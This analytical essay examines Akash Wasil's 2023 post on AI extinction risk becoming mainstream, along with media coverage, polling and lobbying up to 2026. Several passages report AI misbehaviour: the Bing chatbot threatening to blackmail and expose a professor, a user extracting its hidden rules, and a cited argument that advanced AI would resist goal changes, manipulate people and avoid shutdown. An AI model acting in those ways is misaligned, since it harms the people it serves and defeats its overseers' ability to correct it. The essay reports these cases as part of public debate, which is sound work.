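# Akash Wasil's 2023 catalogue of AI risk in the mainstream media

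## The post: its argument and its examples

*The Overton Window widens*, by Akash Wasil, is a short post about how strange it looks to worry in public that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Wasil, who wrote regularly about AI safety, published it on 23 March 2023 on two online forums: LessWrong, where people discuss rationality and AI, and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He thought the worry had already become less strange than the people who held it believed. After about a page of argument, he listed twelve articles, four sets of quotations from AI executives and companies, and two poll figures as evidence.

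An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, the usual fear is of a future system that is more capable than its makers, pursues a goal they did not intend, and can stop them from correcting it.

The Overton window is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the 1990s he used the idea to explain that politicians back only a few of the possible policies on any issue because voters won't accept the rest. The term is now commonly used more loosely, to mean the range of positions that people can hold in public at a given time without serious political or social consequences. Wasil used it in this looser sense. He wrote about whether listeners would take a speaker seriously and said little about legislation.

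### The months before the post

OpenAI introduced the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). In early February Microsoft gave a small group of users a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* described how Marvin von Hagen, a German student, coaxed out what looked like the Bing chatbot's internal rules. When he later asked it about himself, it called him a potential threat. It also sent Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, messages threatening to blackmail, hack and expose him, which then vanished from the screen. Von Hagen told the magazine that many people used to assume that those who warned about AI had read too much science fiction, but "now it's part of a consumer product, more people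 are noticing."

Later that month Eliezer Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known proponent of this view. One reader of *The Overton Window widens* reported that entrepreneurs and investors they knew were engaging with the subject for the first time, and that since the episode "Eliezer" was turning into a "first name-only character" among them. Wasil did not list the episode, which appears only in that reader's comment.

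OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March (Fortune, 2023), and the post followed nine days later. It was published before the pause letter was, in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute published it only in the last days of the month. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, which argued that a pause was not enough, came out on 29 March, according to Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*.

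### The argument

Wasil wrote for people who were "nervous about expressing concerns that AI might overpower humanity". They expected to look odd, and they expected that looking odd would cost them a hearing. He made no attempt to show that the risk is real, since his readers mostly believed that already. What he wanted to correct was their estimate of the social price of saying so. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

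1. Major news outlets, among them the New York Times, CNBC and TIME, publish articles about AI risk. Some of these interview AI safety experts, mention extinction and call for regulation.
2. Famous people voice the worry too. Wasil's test of fame was whether his mother had heard of them, and he named Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.
3. So do the heads of the companies building the technology, who also ask for caution and for government regulation.
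4. Someone who talks openly about AI x-risk will therefore look less odd than they fear.

Wasil did not spell out how the first three steps lead to the fourth. The reasoning is presumably that listeners have already heard of the idea, or that a speaker they doubt can cite someone they respect.

He then added, as a "somewhat more speculative interpretation", that both short-term and long-term risks from AI were becoming mainstream, and that this would probably continue "whether we want it to or not". This claim about a trend is much bigger than the first four steps, which concern where the window stood on one day in March 2023. The list is poor evidence for it, because eleven of the twelve articles date from a span of about ten weeks and Wasil had no count from any earlier period to compare them with.

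Three disclaimers limit the argument. Wasil did not claim that things were in great shape, or that the journalists, celebrities and executives had the problem under control. He did not vouch for the quality or accuracy of everything they said. He also did not deny that talking about AI risk sometimes damages a reputation, only concluding that the harm is less than nervous people think.

Wasil said he searched for about an hour, asked his Facebook friends and some Slack channels, and invited readers to add more examples. Because he was looking for examples, he would have left out counterexamples, such as a column mocking the idea of AI risk. His list is enough to show that a person can publish this view in TIME, but it can't show how much of the press took the view seriously.

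### The twelve articles

Some of the entries mention extinction explicitly. Klein (2023), in *This Changes Everything*, a New York Times column of 12 March, asked readers whether they would work on a technology that they thought had a 10 percent chance of "wiping out humanity". The figure was the median answer in a 2022 survey of AI researchers. The same survey came up in an NBC Nightly News interview with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin, who together founded the Center for Humane Technology. Hummel (2023), in *The Unregulated Dangers of A.I.*, dates the interview to Wednesday 22 March, the day before the post. In the transcript, which a LessWrong user posted as *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, the presenter, Lester Holt, brings up human extinction. Asked about the odds, Raskin said he didn't know. He then invited Holt to imagine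 boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone. Harris wanted the companies to reach an agreement like the treaty that ended nuclear tests above ground.

The other entry of this kind is from December 2014, when Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Wasil noted that this was the only article on his list that was not recent.

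TIME supplied three entries. Only one, the 27 February opinion piece *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023), sets out the case for x-risk step by step. It begins with artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do any cognitive task at human level. Such an AI could do AI research, so it could improve itself, and each improved version could improve the next. Barten and Yampolskiy would expect a system with a goal to resist having that goal changed, since the change would defeat its current goal, and to gather resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Their example is an AI asked for a universal vaccine against a virus like the one behind COVID-19. Because the virus mutates in humans, and fewer humans would mean fewer mutations, the AI might design a vaccine that raises infertility or mortality. They call the danger an existential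 risk and never use the word "extinction", though the vaccine example leaves little doubt that they mean it.

Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist known in AI safety. Both were committed advocates before TIME published their article, so it is good evidence that an editor would print the view but weak evidence that journalists had come to share it.

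TIME's report on the Bing chatbot was staff journalism, and its strongest words came from a source. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, said he expected systems like Bing to become "existentially dangerous". TIME also reported the fear that future systems might manipulate people and prevent anyone from switching them off. The reporter called this the realm of science fiction but added that AI companies took it seriously enough to hire hundreds of people with the relevant expertise. The third entry, TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023), is a 12 January interview with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Extinction did not come up, but Hassabis warned that AI was close to producing tools that could badly damage human civilisation, and he urged competitors to be more careful.

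Two more entries, from CNBC and the New York Post, both cover Elon Musk's video address to the World Government Summit in Dubai on 15 February. CNBC reported that Musk called AI one of the biggest risks to the future of civilisation. Hetzner (2023) quotes him at greater length in *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create*, and the longer quotation is less stark. Musk asked what the biggest risks to civilisation were, and answered that AI held both great promise and great danger, much as nuclear physics had produced both power stations and bombs. But he also said that AI was a bigger risk to society than cars, planes or medicine. He wanted a regulator like those for road and air safety, and thought it might be good if that slowed AI down a little.

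Gates's entry supports the argument less than its place there suggests. It is an essay he published on his own website on 21 March, so it is not evidence of what editors would print. He granted that a machine might decide that humans are a threat or stop caring about them, but he judged this problem "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances. He thought superintelligence might be a decade or a century away, though he expected the questions to grow more pressing with time.

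The two articles in Vox are about speed. Kelsey Piper's *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023), from February, starts from a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that "the race starts today", and raises the worry that safety could become an afterthought. Sigal Samuel's piece of 20 March argues for deliberately slowing AI down. She compares AI to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but says that nobody has yet built the catastrophic version of AI and people can still choose not to. HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* reproduces the passage in which she borrows the logic of quarantine, arguing that more investment in safety would flatten the curve of AI progress and give society time to adapt. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, answers the obvious objection about China. She thinks talk of an arms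 race wrongly assumes that whoever finishes first wins.

The remaining article, from CNN, does not discuss x-risk. Wolf (2023) interviewed Reid Blackman, an adviser on digital ethics, on 18 March about biased and unreliable software, such as an Amazon program for sorting job applications that learned to reject women. Wasil noted that the article dealt with short-term risks but included it for Blackman's argument that companies cannot regulate themselves. Its inclusion shows that Wasil uses his terms somewhat loosely. The first step of his argument is about "AI risk", which can include discriminatory hiring, but he concludes that mainstream outlets and famous people are "talking openly about AI x-risk", and only part of his list supports that conclusion.

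### The executives and the polls

The post quotes Sam Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and that humanity might not be able to survive it. Wasil used the line in his summary to show what leaders of major AI labs say. But Altman wrote it in February of that year, when he ran a start-up investment firm, and Hetzner dates OpenAI's founding to December. The quotation from 2023 is milder but supports the argument better, because Altman was by then OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, but that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential".

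Both quotations from Hassabis come from the TIME interview, which the catalogue therefore includes twice, as an article and as an executive's testimony. The better known quotation advises against "moving fast and breaking things", an allusion to an old Facebook motto. The passages from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, are more technical. Anthropic stated that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It said competitive races could lead companies or governments to deploy untrustworthy systems anyway, with catastrophic results if the systems pursued dangerous goals or made innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. It also warned that disruption to jobs and to the balance of power could itself be catastrophic.

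Wasil reports that in a Monmouth University survey, 55 percent of Americans said AI could eventually pose an existential threat, and 55 percent favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. These poll figures are the only items in the catalogue about ordinary people, the audience most of his nervous readers would be talking to.

### What readers added

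Readers took up the invitation to extend the list. One added a Fox News story in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity. He replied, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Hinton had also previously expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now expected it in 20 or less. Another reader added a New York Times essay of 24 March by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune summarised it as a warning that releasing AI irresponsibly threatened the foundations of society.

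One commenter on *The Overton Window widens* thought a wider window would do harm, because people give bad news too much weight and would become more pessimistic than progress on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) warranted. Another had liked AI safety when it was about building things well, but felt that it had turned into fear and opposition to progress.

Barten, who co-wrote one of the listed pieces, was pleased but pointed out that Hawking, Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been speaking out for close to a decade without changing the common understanding. This is a problem for Wasil's second step, because if famous voices were enough, the window should have moved years earlier. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the EA Forum copy of Wasil's post, observed that the public had watched AI threaten humanity for decades in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The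 Terminator*, and had apparently dismissed it as "just science fiction". He suspected that journalists who ignored the films did listen to technology billionaires and top scientists.

The largest gap readers found was in government. The reader who brought in Hinton was not really aware of any US policymaker who had discussed existential risk from AI, and offered the closest examples they had. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had called in the New York Times for a dedicated agency to regulate AI. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had just tweeted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and that "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Many people told him the chemistry claim was wrong or overblown. He replied that it was easy and fun to shame policymakers over terminology, and that he was pretty sure he had the premise right.

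## Does press coverage make a view acceptable to voice?

Wasil wrote that AI risk was becoming "more mainstream", which could mean at least three things: that newspapers report the view, that an ordinary person can voice it at work or over dinner without losing standing, or that a politician can act on it, say by sponsoring a bill, without suffering politically later. One can easily be true without the others. Wasil had evidence of the first and used it to conclude the second. But newspapers also report on people who believe the Earth is flat, and this doesn't make their colleagues respect them more.

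### How coverage might help a speaker

Coverage protects a nervous speaker only if the listener has come across it or trusts the speaker's account of it. The coverage also has to present the worry as one that a sensible person could hold. TIME's report on the Bing chatbot, with its remark about science fiction, only partly did this. Finally, respect for the person quoted has to carry over to the speaker, which seems the condition least likely to hold. Stephen Hawking could say something strange to the BBC without anyone deciding he was a crank, but a junior civil servant who repeats it has much less standing.

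Coverage could also make a view easier to voice when the listener has read none of it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people are very good at picking up social cues. Listeners tend to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker does, and are more likely to take a threat seriously if the speaker acts as if it is obvious and serious. On this account, a speaker who read Wasil's list would feel less odd about the view and therefore sound less odd. One reader commented that Soares's essay had helped them stop thinking they needed to understand everything about AI before they could say they were worried. That is a single anecdote, but it describes the effect Wasil was after.

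Legislation is even harder, because a law that restrains AI companies costs them money, and they have reason to fight it no matter how respectable the worry behind it has become.

### What the catalogue can show

The twelve articles in Wasil's catalogue provide fewer than twelve separate pieces of evidence. Counting the two reports of Musk's speech as one and excluding the CNN interview, Gates's self-published essay and the old Hawking article leaves eight. Two of those, Klein's column and the NBC interview, rely on the same survey.

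The starkest quotations, from Hawking and Altman, are also the oldest. If anything, they are slight evidence against a change in 2023, because they show that a famous physicist and a prominent investor could already say such things eight years earlier. Testing whether the view was becoming more acceptable to voice would require a count from an earlier period, which Wasil lacked, and a count of the articles about AI that never mentioned the worry.

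Wasil could fairly reply that his main point didn't require any of this. His readers believed something close to "serious people don't say this in public", and one good counterexample, such as Klein's column, is enough to refute that. But this reply doesn't support the more speculative claim about a trend.

A counterexample shows only that someone like the speaker can voice the view. Most people in the catalogue are billionaires, columnists or company heads. The closest to Wasil's readers are probably Barten, Yampolskiy and Leahy, but they had already built careers around the subject and had little to lose by mentioning it.

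### The 10 percent figure

The 10 percent figure in Klein's column came up repeatedly in those weeks, and its path into the press shows how coverage can make a view easier to voice. It came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a small research group, which contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of these, 738 replied, or 17 percent. In one question, the group asked how likely it was that "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" would result from "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems". The median answer was 10 percent.

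Klein quoted the survey question in full, but when he put it to his readers he asked only about extinction and left out disempowerment. On NBC, Raskin used the figure in his aeroplane comparison. Two days later he, Harris and Harari opened their New York Times essay with the same survey. They described the respondents as more than 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, and reported that half of them put the risk at 10 percent or higher.

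That description makes the survey result sound stronger than it is. AI Impacts put this question to only a random portion of the 738, so "half" refers to half of a much smaller group. A different portion was asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment by any route, and their median was lower, at 5 percent. The two results are inconsistent, because the broader risk includes losing control of AI and so can't be smaller. AI Impacts thought the cause might be noise, or people's tendency to find a more detailed story more believable. The response rate was also low, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The aeroplane comparison makes the estimate seem better founded than it is, because aircraft engineers have crash records and test results to work from, while AI researchers have no past extinctions to study.

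Still, AI Impacts got the same two medians, 5 and 10 percent, when it repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents, so the figure was not a fluke of one small sample. The estimates are guesses, even if many researchers share them, but "many AI researchers think there is a real chance of this" was a fair summary in March 2023 and remained one afterwards.

The survey probably appealed to journalists because it let them raise extinction without vouching for it. An ordinary speaker can do the same. Soares similarly recommends asking a dismissive listener what they know that Nobel laureates, lab heads and the most cited researchers in the field don't. But quoting odds can backfire. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* pointed out that people are constantly told to worry about a tiny chance of a huge disaster, and have learned to ignore such appeals. Soares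 agreed that this way of arguing does damage, and said that hardly anyone who has studied AI danger thinks the chance is really small.

### What the press covered

A sample not picked to make a point is a better guide to the press than an hour's search. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, started with 1.2 million links to English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept those from national news outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking site had rated, and could download 42,853 articles. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify and summarise the harms in each article. It found harms in 16,312 articles, from 157 outlets in 27 countries, and sorted the harms into categories that the researchers had developed by hand from a sample of 1,060 harms. An article could fall into several categories.

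| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, elections, deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, lost creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, violent or sexual content) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

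About 1,180 articles covered existential risk, so Wasil was right that the press would print this view. These made up less than 3 percent of the AI articles the researchers downloaded, though. Someone who followed the news would have come across the idea, but would have read about lost jobs and faked videos far more often.

These numbers are rough. GPT-4o's sorting scored 0.60 on average, where 1 is perfect. It caught at least 70 percent of the true cases in some categories, including existential risk, but some of the 1,180 articles are probably mislabelled. The method also counts any article that mentions a harm, whether or not the writer took it seriously. Most articles couldn't be downloaded, often because of paywalls, so the sample has few from outlets like the New York Times, where Wasil found his first example. The shares combine nearly three years of articles, so they can't show whether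 coverage of extinction rose in 2023.

The political leaning of the outlet made some difference. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examined 12,385 articles from six countries using different categories, one of which combines extinction with ordinary failures of AI systems. That category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles. Within it, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems and weak guardrails. The researchers found no politicised language in this category, though they did find it elsewhere, for instance in complaints on the right that the government would make AI "woke" and on the left that AI would spread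 far-right conspiracy theories. Up to late 2024, at least, worrying about extinction did not clearly mark someone as belonging to one political side, which is mildly good news for anyone nervous about voicing that worry.

### What happened to people who spoke

None of this measures what happens to people who voice the worry. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that people had kept their anxiety about AI to themselves for fear of looking like scaremongering Luddites. This supports Wasil's description of his readers, but it's evidence of the reaction people expected, and doesn't show whether they were right to expect it.

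Soares thinks they were wrong, and his evidence is mostly from personal experience. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years.

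He also describes the search for endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People they were distantly connected to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. Most famous strangers didn't answer, and most people working in AI declined to comment.

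Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but by June 2025 none of them was willing to endorse it in public. This suggests that even members who found the argument persuasive still thought that being associated with it was risky.

Soares's main example of excessive caution is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that the advice was wrong, since the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the bill had been too cautious. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were attacking AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry, and he thought a bill that required only annual reports encouraged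 that view, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for so little. He admits that the veto fits both theories. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of where the Overton window was, but that the success of bluntness in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

One commenter argued that it's a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, who may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're an idiot. A second objection was that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and that it was hard to name anyone who would have switched to supporting it. Soares conceded that he recalled thinking, when he gave the advice, that a more explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation.

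The objection that matters most for Wasil's argument came from a commenter who thought the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, better AI may have caused both the articles and the new willingness to speak, without either causing the other. Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before the AI advances that most visibly changed the conversation. He also credited blunt advocates with some of the shift. Both explanations could easily be true, and nobody in the thread had a way to separate their effects.

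### Lawmakers who had not heard

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, goes further than Soares and argues that thinking about the Overton window has itself misled people. Gabriel Alfour designed the lobbying plan of ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Before the campaign began, he says, many policy experts warned him that politicians could not hear about extinction or binding regulation. ControlAI then briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign statement. He found persuasion the easiest part, because lawmakers care about staying alive. Most of them had never heard the argument before.

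This supports Wasil's conclusion but is still awkward for him. If most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had not heard of extinction risk from AI, then two or three years of coverage had not reached them, and something other than the press probably made them receptive. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI's earlier meetings, between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, and the rest in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

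The 112 signatures are weaker evidence than they sound. A commenter on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* counted only 35 of the 650 members of the Commons among them, and noted that a motion about the dangers of chatbots, which has nothing to do with extinction, had gathered 33 signatures there. The same commenter looked up five of the 35 and found a speech on superintelligence from one and, from the other four, either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. The statement is also worded cautiously enough that a lawmaker can sign it without saying that AI might kill everyone. On extinction, it only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk a global priority. The signatories themselves say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate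 the most powerful AI.

Alfour replied that he was answering people who had said such conversations were impossible, and the signatures are evidence against that claim. Another commenter argued that attention and information may be enough to get a statement signed, but that a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires lawmakers to accept the worldview behind it.

*tlevin's Shortform* argues that asking for too much can make things worse, and that people in AI policy rely too heavily on the idea that bold proposals widen the range of acceptable views (the Overton window). A radical proposal can make its backers and their allies look unreasonable. Small reforms are hard to reverse, and each one makes the next look less extreme. tlevin thinks the more effective people in Washington tend to pursue small reforms, but knows of little systematic evidence for either side.

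Some politicians have since tried to do more than sign their names. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, US Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack that one of its own tests had set off, and Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. In Britain, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment in March 2026 that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in a catastrophic emergency. The amendment demands far more than SB 1047's annual reports, so its reception would partly test tlevin's warning, but the Commons had not yet considered it when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* appeared.

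## Did the public come to share the worry?

People can think AI might end humanity without worrying much about it, and they can worry about it but still vote based on other issues. Polls therefore need separate questions about belief, worry and salience (how high people rank an issue among those they care about), and in American polls the answers differ widely. In most years since 2023, nearly half of Americans have said they are concerned about AI ending the human race. Between a quarter and a half think it likely, depending on the question. Only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues.

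### The Monmouth poll

Wasil's figure of 55 percent comes from a telephone poll of 805 adults that Monmouth University ran from 26 to 30 January 2023. He described it as the share who said AI could pose an existential threat. But Monmouth had asked how worried people were that it could, and 25 percent were very worried and 30 percent somewhat worried. Stein-Perlman (2023) described the figure the same way in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, written for AI Impacts the day after the results came out, and Wasil may have taken the description from there.

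Taken literally, the slip is harmless. Anyone who worries that AI could threaten humanity presumably believes that it could. Some people who don't worry believe it too, so the total share is probably above 55 percent. But a reader of the post could easily take the figure as the share who expect a disaster, and Monmouth didn't ask how likely people thought a disaster was.

The share who were worried rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 55 percent in 2023. That 11-point rise is probably too big to be sampling error, even with a margin of 5.7 points on the newer figure. Most of the other answers hardly changed. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42 percent to 41 percent. So more Americans had come to fear this one outcome, but they had not turned against AI in general.

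The articles in Wasil's catalogue can't explain the rise, because only two of the twelve, the Hawking story and the Hassabis interview, came out before Monmouth finished its polling calls. This timing helps Wasil's case in one way, because many of the people his readers were nervous about talking to were already worried before most of the articles appeared.

Monmouth also found about the same level of worry among people who had heard a lot about AI developments and people who had heard little or nothing. This is only weak evidence that coverage doesn't spread the worry, because the two groups differ in other ways. Adults under 35 were more likely than average to have heard a lot, but 46 percent of them were worried, compared with 61 percent of people over 55. Coverage could have made young people more worried than they would otherwise have been, and a simple comparison would miss that. To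 find out, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after they read the news.

### One question over three years

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked in April 2023, just after the pause letter, following a question about the pause that quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Some people objected that this would frighten respondents. YouGov got the same result in a second poll that month, which moved the pause question to the end, listed eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI, and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, as 10 percent did.

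The later results in the table come from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), except for the one from late 2024, which Nanji reports in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

| When | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first poll | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 2023, second poll | 1,000 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
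| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The smaller polls have margins of error of about 3 or 4 points, so the first dip could be noise. The fall to 36 percent and the recovery to 45 are too large to be noise. The fall counts against the idea that worry grows as coverage accumulates, and by the spring of 2026, after three years of articles, interviews and open letters, the figure was about where it began.

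Pew Research Center regularly asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share answering "more concerned" jumped from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and has stayed near there. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, about half or more of every age group gave that answer. The jump fits Wasil's guess that worry was becoming mainstream, and the period includes the months his catalogue covers. But millions of people also first used ChatGPT in those months, and Pew's question covers any concern about AI, including jobs and privacy. This broader concern held steady through 2024 while worry about extinction fell by ten points, so a change in one doesn't reliably indicate a change in the other.

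Other surveys of general attitudes also show different trends. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 73 percent were worried about the increased use of AI, up slightly from 68 percent in 2023. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026.

### What the wording does

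In YouGov's second poll in April 2023, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Two thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about world war. Alien invasion ranked last, but 25 percent were still at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity. Presumably few of them worry about it much, and the same must be true of some who said they were concerned about AI.

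Naming a cause also seems to prompt concern. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI alone a few questions later. AI Impacts found the same kind of inconsistency among researchers. In another YouGov survey, from 2026, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, again no higher than the figure for AI, even though AI is a technology.

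Several polls followed in September 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73 percent compares with YouGov's 45 percent in the spring. Some of the gap may be a real change over five months. But Quinnipiac asked about a much weaker claim than YouGov, which asked how concerned people were that AI will end the human race. YouGov's respondents could also choose "not sure", and 18 percent did, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion.

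Questions about belief vary just as much. In April 2023, 44 percent told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13 to 15 September 2026 asked about the size of the risk instead. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it almost certain, 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 22 percent thought it very small or nonexistent. The headline figure of "about two thirds" includes the people who answered "moderate", and without them it would be 37 percent.

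Poll results on what to do about AI depend heavily on the options offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause in polls seem willing to accept a slowdown instead.

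Adding arguments to a question had much less effect. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent when the question quoted the technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent when it quoted their critics as well.

A large majority for "concerned about human survival" also doesn't mean that most people share Wasil's particular fear, of a system that its makers can't control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov ran for Anthropic in November and December 2025, criminal use, surveillance and terrorism worried more people than AI "going rogue", according to The Decoder. The fear of losing control is still common, though.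 CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

The September polls also bear on Wasil's use of AI executives as respectable sources. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. Quoting Sam Altman may persuade listeners that his worry is sincere, but it won't necessarily make the person quoting him look sensible.

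### A growing gap between left and right

In 2023, 45 percent of conservatives and 42 percent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the liberal figure had risen to 61 percent, while the conservative figure was 44, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and moderates' views did not change, this would lift the national figure four or five points above its 2023 level, to around 50 percent. In the spring, the national figure had still been 45 percent.

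The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29 percent of Republicans. In the Politico poll a few days earlier, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

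Trust in AI has also shifted along party lines. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans, while the overall figure barely changed. Trump, who took office again in that period, has dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed slowing AI down. His position likely explains the shift, since people often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from their party's leaders, but the surveys don't test this.

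The parties are closer on regulation. Rutgers found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans want strict rules for AI. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 70 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans favoured a federal agency for AI. The questions differ, and some Republicans may dislike new agencies more than rules.

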